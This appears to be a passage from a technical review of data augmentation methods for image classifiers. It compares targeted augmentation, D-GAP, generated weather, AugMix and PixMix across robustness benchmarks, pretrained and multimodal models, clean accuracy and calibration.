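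| Example | Helps identify the species? | Varies between cameras? |
|---|---|---|
| The animal's appearance | Yes | No |
| The direction it faces | No | No |
| Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Yes | Yes |
| The exact arrangement of trees | No | Yes |

Habitat is a difficult case because it differs from camera to camera but also helps identify the animal. African elephants, for example, don't live in Guatemalan forests. Many of the photographs are also too dark or blurred to identify the animal without using the habitat.

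A generic augmentation, such as mirroring, mostly changes features that neither identify the species nor vary between cameras. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between cameras, including habitat. A targeted augmentation randomises the trees but keeps the habitat.

### Why more images from the same places don't help

If the only camera that photographs elephants also has a dead tree in view, a network may learn that dead trees mean elephants. Photographs from other cameras will correct this mistake, but more photographs from the same camera will not.

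Gao and colleagues analyse this problem in a linear regression with unlimited images from each of $D$ training settings. Suppose $p$ features vary between settings, and only $q$ of them are useful. Let $C$ be the extra squared error, compared with the best possible model, of a model that ignores all $p$ features. The average extra error in new settings is then:

- exactly $C$ with domain-invariant augmentation, however many training settings there are;
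- at least $C(1 - D/p)$ with generic augmentation or none, if $D$ is smaller than $p$;
- at most an amount that shrinks roughly as $(\ln D)/D$ with targeted augmentation, once $D$ is large enough compared with $q$.

For example, consider a case with 5 useful features, 500 misleading ones and 200 training settings, where the variance between settings is ten times the variance within them. The extra error is then at least 60% of $C$ with generic augmentation and at most about 6% of $C$ with targeted augmentation.

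This result assumes that the augmentation randomises exactly the right features. Unlimited data also puts generic augmentation at a disadvantage. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did reduce the error, because it made individual examples harder to memorise.

### Results on animals, tumours and birdsong

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets, two of them from WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in real use.

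- **iWildCam** has about 130,000 training photographs from 243 wildlife cameras. The test images come from other cameras.
- **Camelyon17** asks whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains a tumour. The training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from another. Hospitals differ in the colour of their stains and in how advanced their patients' cancers are.
- **BirdCalls** contains five-second recordings of 31 bird species, converted into pictures of the sound. Nine microphones supply the training data and three others the test data.

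Copy-Paste, the targeted augmentation for iWildCam, cuts the animal out of its photograph and pastes it onto an empty scene from a training camera that has recorded the same species. This changes the details of the background but roughly preserves the habitat.

For Camelyon17, Stain Color Jitter converts each pixel's colour into amounts of the stains used on the slide. It then changes each amount $S$ to $\alpha S + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is a random number near 1 and $\beta$ is a random number near 0, and converts the results back into a colour. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1.1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, an amount of 0.5 becomes 0.6. The shapes of the cells stay the same.

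The BirdCalls method pastes calls onto background recordings from the same region and varies the picture's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

The table shows results in new settings, in percent. The F1 score combines how many of a network's identifications of a species are correct with how many of that species it finds. Every species has equal weight in the scores here.

| Training | iWildCam (F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | BirdCalls (F1) |
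|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4 | 26.3 |
| CutMix | 28.4 | 60.9 | – |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3 | – |
| Targeted | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

The best general method on BirdCalls, which randomly filters out high or low frequencies, scored 31.8%.

The comparison does not include AugMix, DeepAugment or PixMix. AugMix would probably not have closed the gap, since Jeon and colleagues found that it performed about as well as RandAugment on a group of real-world datasets that included iWildCam and Camelyon17.

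A general improvement in accuracy does not explain the gains either. Stain Color Jitter beat RandAugment by 1.8 points on slides from familiar hospitals and by 15.2 points on slides from the new hospital. On iWildCam, accuracy at new camera locations usually tracks accuracy at familiar ones. The generic augmentations followed that trend, but Copy-Paste was more accurate at new locations than the trend predicted.

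Gao and colleagues also tested whether preserving habitat matters. Pasting animals onto any empty background, regardless of species, lowered the iWildCam score from 36.5% to 34.7%. Ignoring the region lowered the BirdCalls score from 37.8% to 33.7%. Preserving habitat therefore helps, but each method kept more than half of its gain without it, so even rough knowledge of what to randomise was valuable.

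The way an augmentation varies a feature can matter as much as the choice of feature. Wiles and colleagues found that ordinary random colour changes reduced accuracy on Camelyon17, while Stain Color Jitter, which also changes colour, raised it by 25 points in this study.

### D-GAP: finding the changes automatically

Copy-Paste needs outlines of the animals, and Stain Color Jitter needs some knowledge of stains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, try to get similar gains without designing a new augmentation for each dataset.

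Their method uses the wave patterns that make up an image. Each pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its stripes fall. Phase carries most of the information about objects and layout, while amplitude mainly describes general appearance. D-GAP therefore keeps an image's phase and changes its amplitudes:

1. Take a training image and a second image from a different setting.
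2. For each frequency in a chosen window, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the first image's amplitude. This shows how strongly the network responds to that frequency.
3. Convert the size of each gradient into a mixing weight $w$, with larger weights for stronger responses.
4. Replace the first image's amplitude $A_1$ with $(1-w)A_1 + wA_2$, where $A_2$ is the second image's amplitude.
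5. Rebuild the image with its original phase.
6. Blend in an ordinary pixel-by-pixel mixture of the two images, which restores some of the detail lost in step 5.

If the amplitudes are 10 and 4, a weight of 0.7 on the second gives 5.8 and a weight of 0.2 gives 8.8. The method therefore makes the largest changes to the frequencies the network relies on most, on the theory that these often reflect the setting.

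However, a frequency with a large gradient may be either misleading or useful. Wang and colleagues checked which frequencies had the largest gradients in galaxy images. The overlap in these frequencies was 0.555 for different classes seen through the same telescope and 0.545 for the same class seen through different telescopes. The difference is in the direction they predicted but very small.

Their fourth dataset, Galaxy10, trains a network to classify galaxies in images from one telescope survey and tests it on another. These are the results in new settings, in percent:

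| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Best general method | 34.7 | 92.2 | 35.1 | 74.1 |
| D-GAP with fixed low-frequency mixing | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

D-GAP beats the best general method by 2.1 to 9.3 points. Using gradients to guide which frequencies are mixed adds only 0.3 to 2.9 points over always mixing low frequencies, so most of the benefit comes from mixing amplitudes between settings.

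D-GAP's 96.4% on Camelyon17 is not directly comparable with the 90.5% for Stain Color Jitter, because D-GAP starts from a pretrained network. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) found that pretraining on unlabelled images raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 65.2% to 91.4% without any targeted augmentation. On iWildCam, pretraining raised the score only from 30.4% to 31.2%. Pretraining followed by targeted augmentation did better than either alone. D-GAP did about as well as this combination or better, according to its paper.

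D-GAP also needs some information about the shift, namely which setting each image comes from. On Galaxy10, where all the training images come from one survey, it mixed in unlabelled images from the test set. Its largest gain therefore came on a dataset where it could directly copy the look of the new telescope's images.

### Learning to make snow and rain

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) trains a generative network to turn clear photographs into convincing snowy ones, because no simple formula can do this. The network needs a set of clear images and a set of snowy ones, but no labels and no pairs showing the same scene. It learns to separate an image's content from a short list of numbers that describes the conditions. Changing those numbers changes the snow but keeps the content, such as a traffic sign, the same.

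If $G(x, z)$ is the image $x$ under conditions $z$, the classifier $f$ trains to solve

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_z\ \ell(f(G(x,z)), y)\Big].$$

The classifier learns to recognise each sign in the weather that makes the sign hardest to recognise. Finding the exact maximum of the loss is too difficult, so three methods approximate it. Model-based data augmentation picks $z$ at random. Model-based robust training tries several random values and keeps the one with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training adjusts $z$ in small steps that increase the loss.

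*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, January 2026) compared these methods with AugMix on CURE-TSR, a dataset of 14 types of traffic sign with snow and rain at five severity levels. The table shows accuracy in the heaviest rain. "Moderate" generated rain is level 2 and "heavy" is level 5.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clear images only | 57.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 54.0 |
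| AugMix, no consistency loss | 29.7 |
| Random generated rain, heavy | 59.2 |
| Adversarial generated rain, heavy | 62.8 |
| Random generated rain, moderate | 66.1 |
| Adversarial generated rain, moderate | 70.2 |

In the heaviest snow, all three model-based methods reached about 76% when trained with heavy snow, while AugMix fell to about 55%.

AugMix did surprisingly badly in rain, with barely half the accuracy of training on clear images alone, but it helped with unusual weather in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The traffic-sign study used 32-by-32-pixel images and a small network with two convolutional layers, so its result may not apply to larger models.

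An earlier comparison by Robey and colleagues also needs caution. They report that on 50 ImageNet classes, AugMix had an accuracy of 0.6% under ImageNet-C's brightness corruption and 0.7% under contrast. Random guessing would score 2%, and the AugMix paper reports one of its largest gains on contrast, so something probably went wrong in these runs. On fog, AugMix scored 29.1% and their method 24.6%, even though their generator had learned from examples of fog.

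### Does training on one kind of weather help with another?

*From Snow to Rain* tests transfer between severities of the same weather but, despite its title, not between snow and rain. Training on moderate generated rain gave better results on the heaviest rain than training on heavy generated rain did, but for snow the heavy version was better by two or three points.

Robey and colleagues also found that their method transferred from moderate to severe conditions. They trained their generator only on images of clear and moderately snowy signs, yet the classifier reached 70.7% accuracy in the heaviest snow, compared with 60.9% for a network trained directly on labelled images of moderate snow. The gap was larger in haze, where the two reached 70.1% and 47.5% respectively.

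There is some evidence from street scenes that training on one kind of weather can help in another. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, expected each condition's own training images to help most, but training on snow gave a score of 51.4 in fog, while training on fog gave 44.6. This is one unexplained result, but it suggests that training on the condition a model will face is not always best.

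Their study also shows that an elaborate generator may not beat simple effects. They compared a pipeline of simulation and generative models with effects such as colour shifts, blur and overlays on the task of labelling every pixel of a street scene. Averaged over fog, rain, snow and night, the pipeline scored 75.2 and the simple effects 75.3, both about one point above training on clear images. Training on real images of these conditions scored 78.1.

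General augmentation can help with weather too. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), object detectors trained on clear street scenes kept only about half of their performance in realistic simulated fog. Training on style-transferred images raised that share to over 70%, although the style transfer was not designed to imitate fog.

### When is targeting worth the effort?

Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that what matters is how closely the augmented images resemble the test images. If so, a targeted method is the better choice when the change is known and easy to imitate, as with stain colours, because it is designed to produce that resemblance, while a general method must be broad enough or lucky enough to do so. Targeting also takes less guesswork when unlabelled images from the new setting are available, because a generator can learn the change from them.

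Some shifts are easy to name but hard to imitate with an augmentation, such as the change from North American to French shop fronts. Text-prompted edits can make more complicated changes, but they may work less well when nobody can name the new style in the prompt.

A targeted augmentation helps little against a change that nobody foresaw. If a hospital randomises stain colours in training, its model is still unprepared for a scanner that blurs the slides, whereas a broad augmentation might help with both. The two approaches can be combined, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether a targeted method keeps its gains when general augmentation is added.

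## Do these augmentations still matter for large pretrained models?

Most of the results so far come from ResNet-50 and other networks trained on ImageNet alone. Many image systems now start from a network pretrained on a far larger collection. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million captioned web pictures, and DINOv2 from 142 million pictures without labels. Web collections already include cartoons, blurred snapshots and heavily compressed files, so distorting the training images may help less. Large models still make many errors on distortions that are rare on the web, and training on those distortions removes most of the errors. The evidence on general methods such as AugMix is much weaker, because the experiments with large pretrained models are small and mostly measure clean accuracy.

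### Augmentation against a billion Instagram images

*The Many Faces of Robustness* made an early comparison between augmentation and web-scale pretraining. It used three versions of ResNeXt-101, a network with about 88 million parameters:

| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.7 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 10.2 |
| ImageNet, after pretraining on a billion Instagram images | 17.8 | 51.7 | 24.2 | 45.4 |
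| ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 11.5 |

Augmentation clearly beat Instagram pretraining on corruptions. It had lower error on 13 of the 15, all except fog and brightness, and excluding the noise corruptions only reduces its lead from 7.2 points to 5.2. According to the paper's abstract, its method outperforms models pretrained with 1,000 times more labelled data. That is true of corruptions, but the Instagram model was far better on renditions and hard photographs.

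The result on renditions is hard to interpret because the model trained on Instagram images may have already seen renditions. Artistic pictures are common on Instagram, and there is no reason to think anyone left them out, as ImageNet's annotators did. The researchers could not examine the images to check.

Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K gives a more controlled comparison. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.8, close to AugMix's 65.3. Errors on real blurry photographs were also nearly equal, at 54.8% and 54.4%. But the extra data lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.0 for AugMix. More data of this kind can therefore replace AugMix on corruptions, but it helped much less on renditions such as drawings.

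### Newer models on the old tests

Models have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a vision transformer of the same name with about 7 billion parameters, more than 250 times as many as ResNet-50. The paper compares it with other large models by training a linear classifier on each frozen model's outputs. SigLIP 2 and PE-core, like CLIP, were trained on captioned images, while the two DINO models were trained on images alone.

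| Model | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 30.0 | 92.2 | 84.6 |
| DINOv2 | 24.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| PE-core | 22.7 | 92.2 | 89.0 |
| DINOv3 | 19.6 | 91.1 | 86.9 |

ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix reached only 46.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R and 3.9% on ImageNet-A. No augmentation of ImageNet photographs has come close to closing that gap.

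Some of these models still train with augmentation, though. The DINO models learn to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, which resembles AugMix's consistency loss. This may be one reason DINOv2 does better than SigLIP 2 on corruptions despite doing much worse on renditions, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

Ordinary corruptions still reduce the accuracy of large pretrained models somewhat. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them, including blur, noise and compression, at a range of strengths. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 68.4% without corruption and fell by 4.5 points on average, and by 9.4 under glass blur. A large DINOv2 model started at 86.6% and lost 1.9 points on average.

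Web-scale training does not guarantee robustness even to slight noise. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, all trained on captioned images, in six practical settings. ALIGN was the most accurate at recognising people in clean images, but slight noise reduced its accuracy almost to chance, while CLIP and SigLIP were robust to it.

### LAION-C

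ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to models trained on web collections such as LAION-400M, so a good score could mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar images or that it has already seen plenty of blur and noise. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to distinguish between these explanations. They also cite studies showing that tests based on artistic style overlap with LAION-400M.

They looked for distortions that hardly ever occur online, and dropped simpler candidates that current models handled easily. Six remained, each at five strengths:

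- **Mosaic** divides the image into tiles and replaces each with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** slides random rectangles sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.
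- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The images come from the ImageNet validation set, sorted into 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and bottle. With 273 images per category, six distortions and five strengths, the test has about 131,000 images. The researchers set the highest strengths so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing, which gives 6.25% accuracy.

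The LAION-C paper used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares image statistics, to check that its distortions were unfamiliar. The distance from LAION's ordinary images was about 70 for LAION-C and only about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also did much worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity, because a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys more of the picture. ImageNet-C-bar avoids this problem by matching ImageNet-C in difficulty. LAION-C isn't matched this way, and at full strength its shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object.

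#### People against models

Nineteen students with normal or corrected vision classified the same kinds of images in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each completed 600 trials, 11,400 in total, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. Practice rounds used different distortions so that the students could not learn the test distortions in advance.

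The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths.

| | All six | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| EVA-02-L | 66.8 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-L | 57.8 | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 |
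| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 |

The two EVA models, which are large vision transformers, beat even the best people overall. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024 that have long been superseded, beat the average person. Older studies had found that people did far better than networks on distorted images.

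Some of these comparisons are uncertain. Each person apparently saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" for each is the best of about six people. The paper also gives conflicting scores on shapes and stickers. For one large CLIP model, its main table lists 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers, but its breakdown by distortion strength averages about 12% and 45%. The models' lead does not depend on those two distortions, since EVA-02-L averages 70.9% on the other four and the best people average 63.9%.

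Models and people also tend to make different mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest that models sometimes recognise a nearly hidden object from the visible background. The EVA models were also trained partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which may help them recognise objects behind stickers.

#### What does LAION-C say about augmentation?

In the most relevant experiment, Li and colleagues took a very large vision transformer pretrained on LAION-2B and two versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned it directly on the test distortions, using about 336,000 distorted ImageNet training images. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images from the same 16 categories fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

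So even after pretraining on two billion images, augmentation still helped with distortions those images did not contain. The experiment does not show that general augmentation would help, because the model was trained on the same distortions it was tested on. The researchers ran it only to check that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they ask others not to train on LAION-C.

The published scores include no model trained with AugMix, DeepAugment or PixMix. The closest comparison is between two vision transformers of similar size with almost equal clean accuracy. One had strong augmentation and ImageNet-21K pretraining and scored 47.1%, while the other had CLIP pretraining on LAION and scored 36.4%. This is encouraging for augmentation, but the first model also divides images into smaller patches, which could explain the difference. A future test of CutMix would also need care,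 because pasting in pieces of other photographs closely resembles the stickers distortion.

### Training and fine-tuning transformers

Vision transformers trained from scratch seem to need augmentation more than convolutional networks do. *InstructMixup* reports that, on ordinary ImageNet images, Mixup raised a mid-sized transformer's accuracy from 76.7% to 80.8%, but ResNet-50's only from 76.8% to 77.1%. CutMix showed the same pattern. A common explanation is that transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and so memorise the training set more easily. This also fits the earlier finding that AugMix's consistency loss helped a transformer more reliably than ResNet-50.

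The benefit is much smaller once a model has learned from a large dataset. *InstructMixup* also compares augmentations for fine-tuning CLIP and DINOv2 to recognise 200 species of birds and 196 models of cars. These are clean accuracies in percent:

| Fine-tuning | CLIP, birds | CLIP, cars | DINOv2, birds | DINOv2, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.97 | 87.10 | 88.64 | 88.30 |
| PixMix | 80.58 | 88.47 | 88.79 | 88.49 |
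| AugMix | 80.63 | 88.54 | 88.82 | 88.51 |
| InstructMixup | 82.47 | 89.63 | 88.97 | 88.68 |

AugMix scores 0.02 to 0.07 points higher than PixMix, a difference of about two to six test images. This is within the reported uncertainty, so the two methods are effectively tied. AugMix adds 0.7 and 1.4 points to CLIP but only about 0.2 to DINOv2. All 14 augmentations in the comparison left DINOv2 within 0.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning.

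AugMix may still help DINOv2, because its main purpose is to improve accuracy on shifted images, and this experiment included none. The CLIP model is a ResNet-50 and the DINOv2 model is a small transformer, so the difference in their results may not come from pretraining.

AugMix can also help during self-supervised pretraining, at least on ImageNet. Adding it to MoCo v2, which learns to match two altered views of each picture, raised later accuracy in classifying flowers from 80.3% to 81.7% and aircraft from 51.4% to 52.8%. PixMix gave almost the same results. These tests again used clean images, and ImageNet is more than a thousand times smaller than web collections such as LAION-2B.

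#### Consistency losses for pretrained models

Some newer methods keep AugMix's idea of consistent outputs and apply it to a pretrained model's embedding, the list of numbers that summarises an image. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet pictures, each with a JPEG-compressed copy. If $f$ is the original model, $f'$ the new one and $\tilde x$ the compressed copy of image $x$, they minimised the average of

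$$-\cos\big(f'(x), f'(\tilde x)\big) - \lambda \cos\big(f(x), f'(x)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The first term pulls the embeddings of the clean and compressed versions together, and the second keeps the new model close to the original. Without the second term, the model could satisfy the first by giving every picture the same embedding. AugMix avoids this problem by using the original image's label.

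After training, compressed images had embeddings closer to those of the originals, and clean accuracy barely changed. Liu and colleagues had found that more stable embeddings generally go with higher accuracy on distorted images, so accuracy on compressed images probably improved too, but they don't report it. They also trained on only one corruption. Older networks trained that way have failed on other corruptions, which is a reason to test such a model on those too.

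*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* uses two copies of a pretrained DINO model. One stays fixed and receives clean images. The other receives badly distorted versions, some with 90% of their pixels missing, and is trained to reproduce the first copy's embedding, patch features and attention maps. In most settings, this worked better than fine-tuning on labeled distorted images. However, each model was trained and tested on the same single distortion, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would carry over to others.

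None of these studies pretrains the same web-scale model with and without AugMix, DeepAugment or PixMix. Doing that and then testing the models on distortions like those in LAION-C would answer the question much more directly than fine-tuning on images of birds and cars.

### Multimodal models

Many open multimodal models, which answer questions about images, connect a pretrained image network such as CLIP to a language model. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found such models fairly robust to many common corruptions, and presumes that this is because they were trained on so many examples.

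Later tests found more exceptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 49 kinds of distortion. Its main results cover nine of these models on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, which involves more expert reasoning. On MMBench, 64% to 90% of the mild distortions lowered a model's score by no more than one point. But each model lost between 26 and 34 points in its worst case, usually when the image was heavily resampled to a different resolution.

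The table shows the average loss of accuracy from some simpler changes, in percentage points:

| Change to the image | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Equalised brightness | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Autocontrast | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Severely reducing brightness lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points, far less than mild glass blur did. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to changes in spatial structure than in colour or brightness. Oddly, mild glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur, so that result may partly reflect how the researchers generated the blur.

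Blur can also reduce accuracy on tasks that depend on fine detail. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), strong blur reduced accuracy at identifying bird species from 85.6% to 70.5% for a linear classifier on Qwen2.5-VL, and from 69.4% to 40.0% for one on InternVL3. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four models on blurred images paired with misleading documents, and accuracy fell by more than the sum of the losses from each problem alone.

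#### Would augmentation help here?

Saxena and colleagues recommend training multimodal models on resampled, stretched, flipped and blurred images, but they did not test this. Keeping labels correct is also harder in question answering than in classification. Mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change its class, but mirroring a street scene can change the answer to "What is to the left of the car?", and inverting the colours changes the answer to almost any question about colour. Methods designed for classification would therefore have to leave out some operations or change the answers to match.

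Developers also often freeze the image network while training the system to answer questions. Distorting the images at that stage can train the language model to handle poor visual information, but it cannot make the image network more robust.

Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, distort the information that the image network passes on instead of the picture. This information consists of tokens, one list of numbers for each patch. Their method adds noise to some of the tokens for important patches and blanks out some of the less important ones. Training then rewards the language model for recovering the clean features at one of its middle layers, as well as for answering correctly. If $z$ is a token and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the noisy token is

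$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)z + \tau\varepsilon,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the noise. The original remains part of the blend, as it does in AugMix.

Parikh and colleagues report higher accuracy than strong baselines on images with moderate and severe noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. This is evidence that training on distortions can still help a large multimodal model, even when the distortions are not applied to the pixels.

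Changing the image network is another option. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that image networks with large-scale adversarial training handled common corruptions better than earlier robust networks when describing pictures and answering questions about them. The comparison is with other networks built for robustness, so it does not show that they beat ordinary CLIP. Adversarial training had also made ResNet-50 worse on ImageNet-C.

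## What do they do to ordinary accuracy, calibration, anomaly detection and cost?

A method that helps with images unlike the training data may still be a poor choice if it lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, makes the network's confidence less reliable or takes too much compute to train. AugMix and PixMix clearly improve calibration, and with long enough training they don't lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. PixMix's reported gain in anomaly detection largely disappears in a broader comparison. Neither method gives much protection against adversarial attacks.

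### Ordinary accuracy

The papers that introduced AugMix, PixMix and DeepAugment all report small gains in clean accuracy on ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon, who trained a smaller network with each method for their study of flat minima, found losses instead. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | Original papers, ResNet-50 | Yoo and Yoon, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 69.48 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 69.33 |
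| PixMix | 77.4 | 66.86 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 65.05 |
| Random style transfer | – | 54.35 |

The last column comes from one training run per method, so AugMix's loss of 0.15 points means little. The losses for PixMix and DeepAugment are too large to dismiss for that reason.

The most likely explanation is that the networks were small and trained only briefly. Augmentation helps partly by stopping a network from memorising its training images. A ResNet-18 that goes through 1.2 million images only 50 times has little chance to memorise them, so augmentation makes its task harder without much benefit. The original AugMix and PixMix networks were trained for much longer. Hendrycks and colleagues trained longer for PixMix because they expected such methods to need more time to converge.

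Two other results fit this explanation. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) lists two PixMix versions of ResNet-50, one with 77.4% accuracy after 90 epochs and one with 78.2% after 180. Tiny ImageNet has less than a tenth as many training images as ImageNet and is therefore easier to memorise. On that dataset, PixMix raised the accuracy of Yoo and Yoon's ResNet-18 by 2.2 points, and DeepAugment raised it by 4.8.

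The original gains may also be slightly overstated. In the PixMix experiments, Cutout reached 77.4%, the same as PixMix. The ordinary network's 76.1% is the usual figure for a ResNet-50 with no extra training, so part of each method's gain may come from the additional 90 epochs.

A weak baseline can exaggerate a gain even more. On CIFAR-10, Yoo and Yoon found that AugMix raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy from 90.3% to 95.6%. In the AugMix paper, the same architecture improved from 94.8% to 95.1%. Of the 5-point difference between these gains, 4.5 points come from Yoo and Yoon's weaker baseline.

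Some loss of clean accuracy can be worth accepting. In Yoo and Yoon's ImageNet experiment, DeepAugment lost 4.4 points on clean images and gained 12.7 on ImageNet-C. If a share $p$ of the images a model meets have corruptions like these, DeepAugment comes out ahead when

$$12.7\,p > 4.4\,(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 26%. The threshold for PixMix is 25%. Both would be higher if the corruptions were milder than those in ImageNet-C.

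### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues sort a network's $n$ test predictions by confidence and divide them into bins of 100. If $\mathrm{acc}_i$ is the accuracy in bin $B_i$ and $\mathrm{conf}_i$ the average confidence, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is

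$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,(\mathrm{acc}_i - \mathrm{conf}_i)^2}.$$

Suppose two bins hold the same number of predictions. In one, the network is 90% confident and right 60% of the time, and in the other it is 50% confident and right 40% of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 and 10 points, so the RMS calibration error is $\sqrt{(900+100)/2} \approx 22.4$ points.

Good calibration does not require accuracy. A network that guesses at random among ten classes, with 10% confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated.

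The next table gives RMS calibration errors from the AugMix paper, averaged over four architectures. Lower is better.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| CutMix | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial training | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix has the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images. Mixup halves the calibration error on corrupted images but more than doubles it on clean ones, probably because its blended labels train the network to give low confidence even on clear images.

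The PixMix experiments extend the comparison to ImageNet:

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Mixup | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 44.6 |
| CutMix | 6.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 43.5 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 4.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 16.2 |
| PixMix | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 11.0 |

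PixMix roughly halves the error on ImageNet-C and has the lowest error in every column. Its lead on ImageNet-C-bar may come partly from the similarity between that test's wave patterns and the pictures PixMix blends in, but that can't explain its lead on renditions. AugMix also lowers the error in every column, even without its consistency loss. Mixup and CutMix more than double the error on renditions.

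Some of these gains follow from better accuracy, since making fewer mistakes brings an overconfident network's accuracy closer to its confidence. Accuracy doesn't explain all of them, because Stylized ImageNet and AugMix have almost the same mCE in this comparison (70.9 and 71.0) but calibration errors of 6.5 and 9.2 on ImageNet-C.

In PixMix, the unrelated pictures (fractals and feature visualisations) matter more for calibration than for accuracy, where blending images with altered copies of themselves provided most of the benefit. On CIFAR-100-C, using only the altered copies lowered the calibration error from 31.2 to 15.5, while using only the unrelated pictures lowered it to 6.0, which is lower than the full method's 8.1.

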